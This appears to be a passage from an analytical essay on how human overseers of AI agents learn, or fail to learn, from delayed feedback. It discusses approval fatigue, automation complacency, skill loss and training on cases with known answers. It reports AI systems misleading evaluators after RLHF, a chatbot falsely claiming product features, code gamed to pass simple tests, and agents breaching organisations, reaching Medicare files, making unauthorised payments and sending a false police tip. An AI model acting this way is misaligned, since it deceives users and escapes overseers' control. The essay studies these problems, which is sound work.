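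Judging a model by how often it agrees with you is a reasonable rule if you know the subject. If a person is right with probability a, a model is right with probability m, and their errors are unrelated, then on questions with two answers they agree with probability am + (1 − a)(1 − m). Someone who is right 90% of the time will agree with a model that is right 95% of the time on 86% of questions, and with one that is right 70% of the time on only 66%. A knowledgeable person can therefore tell the two models apart without learning which answers were correct. Someone who is right half of the time will agree with any model on 50% of questions, however accurate it is.

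Earlier studies of human advisers found that people can sometimes recognise a good adviser without feedback. In one study that Jones and colleagues discuss, people guessed the dates of historical events, and an adviser who put the US Constitution in 1450 would obviously know little. Their own experiments removed most of these clues. The adviser agreed with each person in exactly two of the first four conversations, whether it was always right or always wrong, so people could not use agreement to judge its accuracy. Outside the laboratory, people may therefore learn somewhat more without feedback than these students did.

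However, agreement is a poor guide for the reviewer because she and the agent can be wrong about the same changes. Each faulty change she approves counts as agreement, so the agent seems more reliable to her when she misses more faults. The reviewer in the earlier example reviewed 25,000 actions in a year and stopped 40 of the 100 faulty ones. If she stopped nothing else, she agreed with the agent 99.84% of the time. If she had caught all 100, she would have agreed 99.6% of the time.

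The style of an answer also affects how much people trust it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that people who read explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o overestimated how often the models were right. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A model also assigns a probability to each possible answer, which gives a measure of its confidence, but users don't normally see these probabilities. When the researchers changed the wording of the explanations to match the model's confidence, people's estimates improved.

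A coding agent's long, assured summary could mislead the reviewer in the same way. The study also suggests that part of the problem could be fixed without waiting to see how the work turns out. If the agent's internal confidence is informative, the agent could state it plainly in the summary. But that would help only with faults the agent is unsure about. If the agent is confident that faulty work is correct, its summary would be worded as assuredly as one for sound work.

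How people interact with a system also seems to affect their judgment of it. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), people who gave a system corrections believed it was less accurate than other participants did, regardless of how its performance actually changed. An overseer whose job is to report errors may therefore come to underrate the system. This effect is in the opposite direction to the high initial trust in the chatbot experiments, but an organisation can't assume the two will cancel out.

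### How people generalise from one answer to the next

An overseer who sees some outcomes still has to decide what they imply about other tasks. AI systems don't acquire abilities in the same order as people, so an agent that correctly writes a difficult search algorithm may still fail at a simple date conversion. Trusting it with the conversion seems safe because success at a hard task usually predicts success at an easy one for human programmers, who have nearly always learned the easy one first.

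In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and asked them to revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 of these judgments on questions from 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. When they did, the changes were regular enough that BERT, a small language model, could learn to predict them.

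The researchers then used BERT's predictions to ask how well people's expectations would fit eight real models. They gave each model a score based on

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where b is a person's belief that the model will answer a question correctly, and y is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The weight α sets how much more a wrong answer counts than a right one. If α is 1, they count equally, which suits someone who would use the model whenever it is more likely than not to be right. Someone who would use it only when at least 99% sure needs an α of 99.

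With equal weights, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models, at 0.569. With an α of 99, it had the worst, at 0.379, while Alpaca, a much weaker model, had the best, at 0.392. A more capable model answers more questions correctly, which leads people to expect it to succeed on others, including those it will get wrong. Llama-2 70B, another model tested, could work out which position a footballer was playing after a series of swaps, but failed on a question with almost the same wording.

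The differences at the high-stakes end are small, and the beliefs behind them are BERT's estimates of how people would react to one answer. Someone who works with an agent every day sees thousands of answers. GPT-4 is also an old model, and people have had time to learn what language models are bad at. The study is better evidence for the general mechanism than for any present-day system. A reviewer bases her expectations of an agent partly on what she knows about human programmers, and where the agent differs from them, her expectations will be wrong until she sees outcomes that correct them.

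### Seeing the result but not the alternative

Long practice with an AI tool doesn't necessarily correct a mistaken impression of it. METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, tested this with 16 experienced developers in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). The developers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

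Before they started, the developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. After the study, they believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks had actually taken 19% longer with AI than without it.

These developers had prompt, accurate information about how long each task took. They didn't know how long the same task would have taken without AI, just as the hiring manager didn't know how the people he turned away would have performed. METR could make the comparison because it assigned tasks at random and pooled all 246. Each developer did only about 15, and those varied so much in size that nobody could have seen a 19% difference in their own work.

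METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, but the comparison was harder to make because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others held back tasks they would have hated to do by hand, as METR explained in *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). The estimates now leaned towards AI saving time, but METR considered them unreliable and thought the true saving was probably larger.

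The 2025 slowdown is therefore weak evidence about current tools. The gap between the developers' beliefs and the measurements is more relevant to oversight, although the trial measured speed, and people may be better or worse at judging faults. The repeat also shows how people can lose a way to correct their beliefs. Once everyone does the work with AI, nobody learns how it would have gone without it, and an organisation that has an agent write all its code will have no recent human code to compare with the agent's.

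### Ratings before and after the outcome

When people approve an AI system's output, they predict that its consequences will be acceptable. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared what people thought of an AI assistant right after using it with what they thought once they knew the consequences. The 200 participants shopped in an online store for products that had to meet a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The store hid the products' features, so participants had to ask a chatbot about them. After deciding whether to buy something, they rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Those who had bought an item then learned whether it met the requirement. Participants rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep the item or return it.

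Both chatbots were versions of Llama-3-8B, a small language model made by Meta. One had learned from ratings given right after a conversation, and the other from ratings given after a simulation of what the customer would get. In both cases, a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, had played the customer during training. The people in the study only tested the chatbots after they were trained.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
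|---|---|---|
| People's rating right after their decision | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Their rating once they knew the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Share who regretted their purchase | 64% | 23% |
| Average value of the decision to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |

A decision had a value of −1 if the item failed the requirement and 0 if the person bought nothing. If the item met the requirement, the value was the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price paid.

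People could not tell the two chatbots apart in their immediate ratings, yet the first had learned to mislead them, for instance by claiming that a television had 8K resolution when it did not. People's immediate ratings were significantly related to the quality of their decisions with the second chatbot, but not with the first. The feeling of having received good advice was therefore a valid cue only with the second, although both chatbots started from the same model and did the same job. Someone who had learned to trust that feeling with the honest chatbot would have had no warning if the dishonest one replaced it.

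The outcomes in this experiment came within minutes, so it measures the value of learning the outcome, not the harm of waiting for it. But it suggests that a company could avoid the wait by running each code change in a simulation and showing the reviewer what happens before she decides. Liang and colleagues argue that such a simulation can be imperfect as long as its errors don't depend on what the assistant has told the user, because the assistant then gains nothing by describing its work too favorably. However, a simulation can reveal only the consequences it covers, so a change with a security hole will look fine if the simulation contains no attacker.

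### When approvals become training data

The first chatbot's dishonesty came from a common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate a model's outputs, and developers train a second model to predict those judgments. They then adjust the original model so that its outputs get high predicted ratings. If the raters overlook a kind of fault, outputs with that fault will tend to score well.

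Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affects the people who evaluate a model's outputs. They trained one small model, LLaMA-2-7B, to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another, Deepseek-Coder-7B, to solve programming problems. They paid 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or students, to judge each answer within three minutes, and 10 engineering and computer science students to judge each program within ten. Each evaluator saw outputs from before and after the training without knowing which was which.

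| Task and training signal | Wrong judgments before RLHF | Wrong judgments after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a signal based on careful judgments of similar answers | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, with a signal based on the general preferences of chatbot users | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Training barely made the models more accurate, but the evaluators approved more of their outputs afterwards. In the first row of the table, people accepted 41% of wrong answers before the training and 65% after it.

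In a pilot study for the programming task, people usually checked a program by writing two or three simple tests. The researchers therefore rewarded the model if its program passed the two simplest tests available for each problem, as a stand-in for human approval. After training, the model more often wrote programs that passed every test the evaluators thought of but failed harder ones. Its programs were also more difficult to read and had fewer of the common mistakes that people look for.

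The signs the evaluators relied on had become less valid, though the evaluators had not lost any skill. Training had removed the visible signs of faults but left many of the faults. Kahneman and Klein's first condition for skilled intuition, valid cues, can therefore fail because of the overseers' own judgments.

The size of the effect may not carry over to current systems. The models were small, the time limits were tight, and a reward based on two simple tests makes this result likely. Developers can also use much stricter automatic tests. But ten minutes for one program is still more time than a reviewer who has to judge 100 actions a day can spend on each action.

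*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that oversight of AI agents could produce a similar effect continuously. Agents ask their users to approve actions all day, and users get tired and begin to approve without looking closely. If the developer counts each approval as a success and trains on it, the agent will tend towards whatever gets approved quickly, such as confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. These make careful review less likely, so the next round of approvals is even weaker evidence that the work is correct. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever developers measure approval and treat it as evidence of correct work.

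In a hypothetical turn of the loop, the agent takes 100 faulty actions a year, 50 obvious and 50 subtle. The reviewer catches 35 of the obvious ones and 5 of the subtle ones. The developer then trains the agent on her decisions, which removes four-fifths of the obvious faults and none of the subtle ones.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious faults | 50 | 10 |
| Subtle faults | 50 | 50 |
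| Faults she catches | 40 | 12 |
| Faults she misses | 60 | 48 |
| Share she catches | 40% | 20% |

The agent has improved, but by less than it will seem to the person overseeing it. She catches 70% fewer faults than before, so the agent will seem to have improved by about that much, but the number of faults she misses has fallen by only 20%. The examples she now learns from are also mostly obvious faults, which hardly matter any more. If training made the agent's faults harder to see, as it did in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, some obvious faults would become subtle, and the number she misses could rise.

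Her rejections would also be poor training data. If most of them are false alarms, as in the earlier example, the developer would teach the agent to avoid things that were fine.

Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a possibility and did not measure it. It depends on developers training on approvals without checking them. Independently auditing a sample of approvals would break the loop, because training would then reward work that auditors had confirmed was correct. They recommend such checks, and accept that human feedback can be part of training if the checks are in place. They doubt that users will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns pages for the user to assess, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way.

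### How reliability reduces checking

People check an automated system less once it has seemed reliable for a while, which researchers call automation complacency. *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports a classic experiment in which participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automated system monitored the gauges for faults. Participants whose system had constant reliability missed many more of its failures than those whose system's reliability rose and fell. The problem did not appear when monitoring the gauges was their only job, so it seems to come from the way people divide their attention between tasks. A reviewer who also has her own code to write would be at greater risk than one who only reviews.

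Complacency affects learning as well as safety, because someone who doesn't check an output gets no practice in checking. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) models this process mathematically. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and Trattner has tested the model only in simulations, not on people.

The model concerns people who learn to judge claims with the help of an AI assistant. Suppose the claim is that a sports drink improves the performance of adults who rarely exercise, and the only evidence is a trial in trained athletes. The assistant's verdict is that the evidence is insufficient. A learner can copy the verdict or check whether the trial tested the kind of people the claim is about. Either way, the learner then receives a correct explanation from another source. Trattner assumes that the learner gains far more from this explanation after checking,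 even incorrectly, than after copying.

Whether people check depends on how reliable they think the assistant is. In the model, this belief is

perceived reliability = (κρ₀ + m) / (κ + n)

Here ρ₀ is how reliable people were initially told the assistant is, n is the number of verdicts they have seen, and m is how many of those proved right. The initial statement counts as much as seeing κ verdicts.

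Suppose a learner hears that the assistant is right 90% of the time and gives that statement as much weight as 10 verdicts she has seen. If she then sees 20 verdicts and two prove wrong, she estimates the assistant's reliability at (9 + 18)/30, or 90%, and stays equally cautious. If all 20 prove right, her estimate rises to 29/30, or about 97%, and she checks less. A warning about errors therefore loses its effect if the learner never sees an error. This fits earlier research that Trattner cites, in which people who had experienced an automated aid's failures checked its advice more than people who had only heard about them.

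Trattner simulated learners who practised on 24 claims over three weekly sessions. They checked 16% of the claims when the assistant was always right and had that reputation, 40% when they had heard that it made errors but it never did, and 57% when it did make errors. They checked every claim when the task could not be done without checking. In a simulated test 90 days later, learners whom the task had forced to check scored about 6 percentage points higher than those with the always-right assistant. These figures follow from the model's assumptions and chosen parameter values.

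The most questionable assumption is that people learn the same amount from a check whatever prompted it. People who distrust an assistant might also check more thoroughly or read the explanation more carefully. Trattner proposes an experiment in which some learners have to check every claim, whether or not they trust the assistant. If distrust affects learning only by prompting checks, it should make no difference to what these learners remember months later. The experiment would need about 530 people in each group to rule out a difference as small as 2 percentage points.

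Experiments give some support to the broader idea that AI help can reduce what people learn. In one that Trattner describes, high-school students who practised mathematics with an unrestricted chatbot did worse on a later exam than students who had practised without one. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. However, these students were learning a subject for the first time, and an experienced engineer may lose less by using AI help.

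The formula also suggests what would happen if errors went unnoticed, although this goes beyond the conditions Trattner set. If two of the 20 verdicts are wrong but nobody discovers it, and the learner counts every verdict without a reported problem as right, the reliability she perceives in the assistant rises to 97% when it should have stayed at 90%. She then checks less, finds fewer of the later errors herself, and has even less reason to doubt the assistant. This is plausible given the experiment on missing outcomes, in which people seemed to fill the gaps with what they expected, but nobody has shown that overseers treat a verdict as right when no problem is reported.

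Trattner leaves open what people learn from practice without correct feedback, and whether skilled people's judgment worsens when an assistant's errors go unnoticed. The model requires a correct explanation after every case. A training course built on planted failures could provide these explanations, but a reviewer who approves 100 actions a day gets them only for the few that visibly fail.

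## What overseers of deployed AI systems get to see

Most experiments on trust in AI last an hour or two. The largest public record of people overseeing an AI agent in their own work concerns Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. Until August 2026, it asked the user for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Its users are in a similar position to the engineer who reviews an agent's changes, but they judge smaller steps while trying to finish their own work.

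### What an approval rate shows

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives a figure of 93% and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The 97% approval rate is weak evidence for Anthropic's inference that many users click through without reading. Most commands are safe, so a careful user would approve nearly all of them too. If 4 in every 1,000 commands were dangerous, a user with perfect judgment would approve 99.6% of requests. Real users reject 30 in every 1,000, and those 30 could include all 4 dangerous commands or none. The rise from 93% to 97% is just as hard to interpret, since the agent may have improved or its users may have grown tired.

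Users reject plans much more often. When the agent describes what it intends to do and asks for approval, they reject 39% of its proposals. A plan comes once, in plain language, and the user can judge it against what she wanted without waiting for an outcome. She may also reject a sound plan because she has changed her mind. The difference suggests that people read some of what they approve, but they might still miss a dangerous command even if they read it as carefully as a plan.

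Many users also arrange to see fewer requests. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a request, and nearly all of those users had rules broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips all requests.

Some serious faults get past manual approval. Anthropic used an AI model to grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, from users who had agreed to share their data. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, comparable to deleting rows from a live database. That percentage is a poor guide to ordinary sessions because the safety system had picked these out as suspicious. It also doesn't measure how many dangerous actions users refused.

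### Growing skill or growing complacency

As Claude Code users gain experience, they more often let the agent run without asking for permission, and they also interrupt it more often. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without asking in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Users with about 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (the work between a user's message and the agent's next stop), and more experienced users did so in about 9%.

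Anthropic's explanation is that users change strategy as they gain experience. Newcomers check every step in advance, while experienced users watch the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may have "more honed instincts" for when to intervene. If so, people can learn to oversee an agent through ordinary use.

The same people may instead be checking less because they have seen few failures, as in the experiments on automation complacency. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers took shortcuts when they oversaw coding agents. The developers assumed that the agent would do what its plan said and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

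The rise in interruptions may not be evidence against complacency, because the change in settings could produce it without any gain in skill. A user who approves each command can refuse a bad one, so she seldom needs to interrupt. Suppose that users at every level of experience interrupt 1% of turns when they approve commands by hand and 21% when the agent runs freely. If the agent runs freely in 20% of turns, they interrupt 5% overall (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21%). If it runs freely in 40%, they interrupt 9%. These rates are invented, but they reproduce the whole increase with no change in skill. Anthropic could test this explanation by comparing newcomers and experienced users within each setting.

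How often users interrupt an AI agent is a poor measure of how many faults they notice. When Anthropic had its model Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some came because the user had enough help to carry on alone. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

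Newcomers and veterans may also differ for reasons other than experience. The users in the comparison had all signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February 2026 averaged about five a day. People who disliked or distrusted the agent are unlikely to have used it that much. The heavy users may have been more willing to let it run freely from the start.

Among Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The staff may have intervened less because the agent needed less help, or they may have relaxed as it improved and missed some of its remaining faults.

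Distinguishing growing skill from growing complacency would require knowing which of the agent's actions were faulty, including those that nobody stopped. An independent team could audit a random sample of actions and follow the same users over time, comparing their decisions on similar tasks with the same model. Users who are becoming more skilled should stop a larger share of faulty actions without stopping a larger share of sound ones, while users who are becoming complacent should stop a smaller share of faulty actions. If users stop a larger share of both, they may only have become quicker to object.

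The closest published evidence is an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This supports the idea that approval fatigue develops within a session, but the testers were not working on their own projects, and the study did not follow anyone for months. Anthropic published the result to explain why it was replacing manual approval with an automated check, so an independent replication would be valuable.

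### Success at the end of a session

Even a company that can analyse hundreds of thousands of sessions sees little of what happens after they end. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) used an AI model to judge whether the user had succeeded in each of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. It counted a session as a "verified success" only if there was also hard evidence, such as passing tests, saved work that matched the task, or the user's explicit confirmation.

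All of that evidence is available by the time the session ends. A code change with a security hole can pass its tests, satisfy the user and count as a verified success. Anthropic says it cannot observe real-world outcomes, such as whether anyone later uses the code or throws it away.

People who showed more knowledge of the subject did better. Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, and users rated intermediate or higher did so in 28% to 33%. Among sessions that ran into trouble, verified success rose from 4% for novices to 15% for experts. Knowing the subject evidently helps people steer an agent to a result they can check immediately. The figures don't show whether it also helps them catch faults that appear later, or whether they learned the subject by working with the agent. The same kind of model judged both expertise and success from the transcripts, so a user who sounded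 confident may have scored well on both.

Like the reviewer's test suite, these records confirm short-term judgments and contain almost nothing that could correct false confidence about long-term ones.

### A semester with a learning assistant

Some overseers learn little about whether their comments had any effect. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight statistics tutors at a German university for three months. 159 students in the course used an AI assistant to discuss their exercises. As part of their job, the tutors read anonymised versions of these conversations, looked for undesirable behaviour, and wrote feedback on at least five conversations a week.

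The lecturer wanted to establish how good the tutors' feedback was before students used an assistant changed in response to it. The researchers therefore used the feedback to change the assistant only once, in the ninth week, when they turned the tutors' recurring complaints into new standing instructions. These were mainly to keep explanations of context short and to give away less in hints.

After six weeks, seven of the eight tutors were unsure what their comments achieved. One said that tutors "don't know whether it helps". They also lacked a common standard for what counted as a fault. One tutor noticed having objected to something in one conversation and taken the opposite view in another. Even with a complete record of what happened to every student, the tutors could not have judged whether a hint gave away too much unless someone had first decided how much the assistant should reveal.

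Faas and colleagues also asked the tutors how much mastery they felt in the work. People usually feel more capable with practice, but between the fifth and ninth weeks only one tutor's sense of mastery rose. The researchers then changed both the interface and the assistant. Tutors could now choose which conversations to review, share interesting ones with each other, message students directly and receive comments on their own feedback. Between the two workshops, the sense of mastery rose for seven tutors and stayed the same for the eighth. But the tutors were still unsure whether their comments made a difference.

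The study involved only eight people and had no comparison group, and several things changed at once, so we can't tell which change helped. It also measured how capable the tutors felt but didn't test whether they had become better at finding faults. It is better evidence that an organisation can run oversight for a whole semester without giving overseers enough information to judge their own work. One tutor valued receiving comments on their feedback but wanted them more often and in real time.

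### When incidents come to light

AI developers' incident reports contain dates that most records of oversight lack. The incidents in the table mostly involve agents in training or testing. The company staff who oversee these agents monitor many of them, often without approving each action, so the delays in these incidents may differ from those an ordinary code reviewer would face.

The dates for the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) covers Anthropic's tests. For the Medicare case, Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) gathers accounts from OpenAI and the press. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* covers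 the prime minister's announcement. Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) and Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (2026) cover the incidents that OpenAI disclosed in October. The remaining two cases are in the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). In the table, "by" marks the latest possible date.

| Incident in 2026 | Happened | Discovered | Disclosed |
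|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models breached three organisations during tests | From April | By 30 July | 30 July |
| Suspected AI agents tried to break into a Canadian government site | 28 May and 9 June | By 28 September | 28 September |
| An OpenAI agent reached non-public Medicare files in Australia | 18 June | Mid-August | 10 September to the agency, 23 September to the public |
| An OpenAI model made an unauthorised cryptocurrency payment | 26 June | September | By 16 October |
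| Two OpenAI incidents that the company rated critical | June | August or September | By 16 October |
| OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 16 July; OpenAI linked it to its agents on 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, late July by OpenAI |
| An Anthropic model sent a false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | By 9 October | 9 October |

OpenAI's staff could learn from the Medicare incident once they found it, about eight weeks after it happened. The Australian agency could not learn from it until almost four weeks later, when OpenAI emailed the agency 84 days after the incident.

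The news then travelled slowly on the Australian side. Bot Mutiny reports that the email went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. They read it on 11 September, told the country's cyber security authorities on 15 September, and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. According to Asianet Newsable, the prime minister said there was no evidence that the agent had accessed any individual's Medicare details.

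OpenAI identified its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack within about a week. The victim had already noticed and announced an intrusion, which gave OpenAI a reason to look. The Medicare access drew no such complaint, and OpenAI found it during a review of older training and testing activity prompted by the Hugging Face attack. Without that attack, OpenAI might have found the Medicare access later or not at all.

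A developer's list of incidents therefore depends on how hard it has searched as well as on how its agents behaved. A developer that never reviewed its old records would have a shorter list. By mid-October, OpenAI's public list had 19 entries, and Financiarul reports that most of the incidents dated from May or June and took months to come to light or reach the public. This doesn't show that OpenAI's agents behaved much worse in those months, because later incidents have had less time to surface.

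Some attributions are also uncertain. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, revealed the Canadian attempts. It said they resembled activity it had linked to OpenAI's agents but that it could not confidently attribute them to the company.

Delays were similar in a broader collection of cases. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) describes Manifold Security's ledger of 59 publicly reported cases between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents did harm their operators had not intended. The median time from the first action to public disclosure was 70 days.

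That figure probably understates how long a typical incident takes to become public. A ledger compiled in October can include an August 2026 incident that took 20 days to come out, but not one that takes 200. Incidents that nobody ever discovers have no disclosure date, so the ledger also can't show what share of incidents become public.

Published cases often lack the details that overseers elsewhere would need to learn much from them. Only 24% of the cases in the ledger came with a full account of the root cause, and only 12% with the exact model and version. An engineer who reads that an agent misused a password learns that this can happen, but to recognise the next case, she would need to know what the agent was doing beforehand and which signs the people in charge could see.

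### When the system changes

Even when a reviewer gets prompt and complete feedback on a system, what they learn can stop applying once the system is replaced. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), participants worked with an AI adviser and learned from experience when to accept its recommendation and when to work out the answer themselves. Partway through, the researchers updated the adviser. The new version was more accurate, but if it made errors in cases where people had learned to rely on the old one, the person and the adviser together did worse than before.

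Bansal and colleagues measure how well an update preserves people's expectations with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

For example, suppose an agent completes 1,000 tasks and gets 50 wrong, all of them involving dates. The reviewer learns to check every date and nothing else, and she catches all 50 errors. The new version gets 30 tasks wrong, of which 10 involve dates and 20 involve currency conversions that the old version got right. It still gets right 930 of the 950 tasks that the old version got right, so its compatibility is about 98%. If the reviewer still checks only dates, she misses the 20 currency errors, even though the agent makes 40% fewer errors than before.

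She would get no warning of this from an overall accuracy figure. Bansal and colleagues also retrained models on more data in three areas, including predictions of hospital deaths and credit risk, and found that compatibility could be surprisingly low even when accuracy improved. They proposed that developers add a penalty during retraining for errors on cases the old version got right, so that the new version is less likely to fail where people have learned to trust it. The penalty can reduce accuracy somewhat.

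Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, estimated in 2026 that the median model to top its capabilities index stays there for about seven weeks. This doesn't measure how often an ordinary workplace changes models. A company may keep one version for a year, or its supplier may update the model several times without changing the ranking.

A workplace that always switched to the leading model would do so about every seven weeks, or 35 working days. If faults took 120 working days to surface, as in the earlier example, the company would have replaced the model at least three times by the time a report arrived. The 70-day median in Manifold's ledger is also longer than seven weeks. On 23 October, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had misbehaved in a test during the summer and said its newer models were less likely to do such things, the Associated Press reports.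 If that is right, some of what overseers could learn from the incident was already out of date.

The work can change even if the model doesn't. According to Anthropic, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026, while the share spent running and configuring software rose from 14% to 21%. Someone who had learned to judge bug fixes from many past examples now had to judge more actions on live systems, where the signs of trouble may differ.

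The supplier can also change which decisions reach the overseer. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default in Claude Code for most individual and small-team subscribers. An automated check now screens each risky action, and if it blocks one, the agent usually looks for a safer approach or asks the user. Manual approval returns only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. In late October, Anthropic announced it would extend the new default to most of its other Claude apps.

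This resembles the earlier case in which a company merged routine changes automatically and sent the reviewer only the intricate ones. A user who approved 97% of requests under the old default learned that requests are almost always safe. The few requests she sees now follow actions the check has found suspicious, so her habit of approving quickly is much riskier. She also gets far less practice, since she no longer sees most of the commands the check allows.

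### Skill after routine use of AI

Less practice could erode an overseer's existing skill as well as keep her from gaining more. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation. The more a system can do by itself, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared she is when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues apply this idea to AI agents.

The best-known evidence with current AI tools comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. Some clinics use AI that marks possible growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a tool at the end of 2021. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the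 three months after the tool was introduced.

Before the tool was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of the 648 examinations they did without it (22.4%). This fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance alone, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as patients' age and sex.

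The study was observational, however, and other things may have changed when the AI was introduced. The centres did more examinations in the later period, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. Nobody re-examined the patients, so the study cannot rule out that the later patients had fewer adenomas. Even with the AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% before they had it. Since such tools usually raise detection, this suggests that something besides a loss of skill had changed. The doctors may also have come to expect the AI's help and made less effort when it was off, which would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

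Colonoscopy also differs from oversight because these doctors were looking for adenomas, not for the AI's mistakes. Their situation is closer to that of an engineer who has relied on an agent for months to point out faults and must now find one by reading the code herself.

If the decline was real, the doctors could hardly have noticed it from their own work. The average doctor did about 34 examinations without AI in the later period. That doctor would have found adenomas in about ten of those patients at the old rate and about eight at the new rate.

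## Training overseers on cases with known answers

A doctor could find out in an afternoon whether her detection rate has slipped by reading recorded examinations whose findings other doctors have already confirmed. Seeing ten patients wouldn't tell her. The same approach suits any job in which people learn outcomes late or never. Somebody collects cases with known answers, puts them into a course or mixes them into the day's work, and tells the learner at once whether each judgment was right.

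An overseer who trains on cases with known answers doesn't have to wait for a fault to surface. She learns whether she was right about the cases she rejected as well as those she approved, and her trainers can include rare faults as often as they like. But someone else chooses the cases, so the training helps only to the extent that they resemble her real work. Radiologists and airport screeners already train this way, and studies of both groups give some idea of how much the training helps and how long the benefit lasts.

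### Simulated experience

Hogarth and colleagues reason that if people judge well only after learning in a kind environment, trainers should build one. Hogarth and Soyer did so in 2011 with probability problems that people typically get wrong. They let people watch the outcomes of a random process one after another, a method called simulated experience. People then answered quite accurately and felt confident in their answers.

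To see how this could help a code reviewer, suppose that 4 in every 1,000 changes have a serious fault, and an automated scanner flags 90% of the faulty changes and 10% of the sound ones. In 1,000 changes, the scanner flags 3.6 faulty ones and 99.6 sound ones on average, so only about 3.5% of flagged changes are faulty, though a reviewer might assume that most are. A reviewer who clicks through 200 simulated flags and sees about seven faults can learn the rough rate without doing the arithmetic.

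She would then be better calibrated about the scanner's warnings, but no better at telling which seven of the 200 flagged changes are faulty. Her trainers also need to know the true rates to simulate them, and with a new AI agent they often don't know how many faults it makes or how many of those ever surface. If they guess wrong, she will learn their guess, and she may well feel sure of it. People in the 2011 experiments also answered within the simulated setting, so those experiments didn't test how long the lesson lasts once people are back at work.

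### Test sets and audits for radiologists

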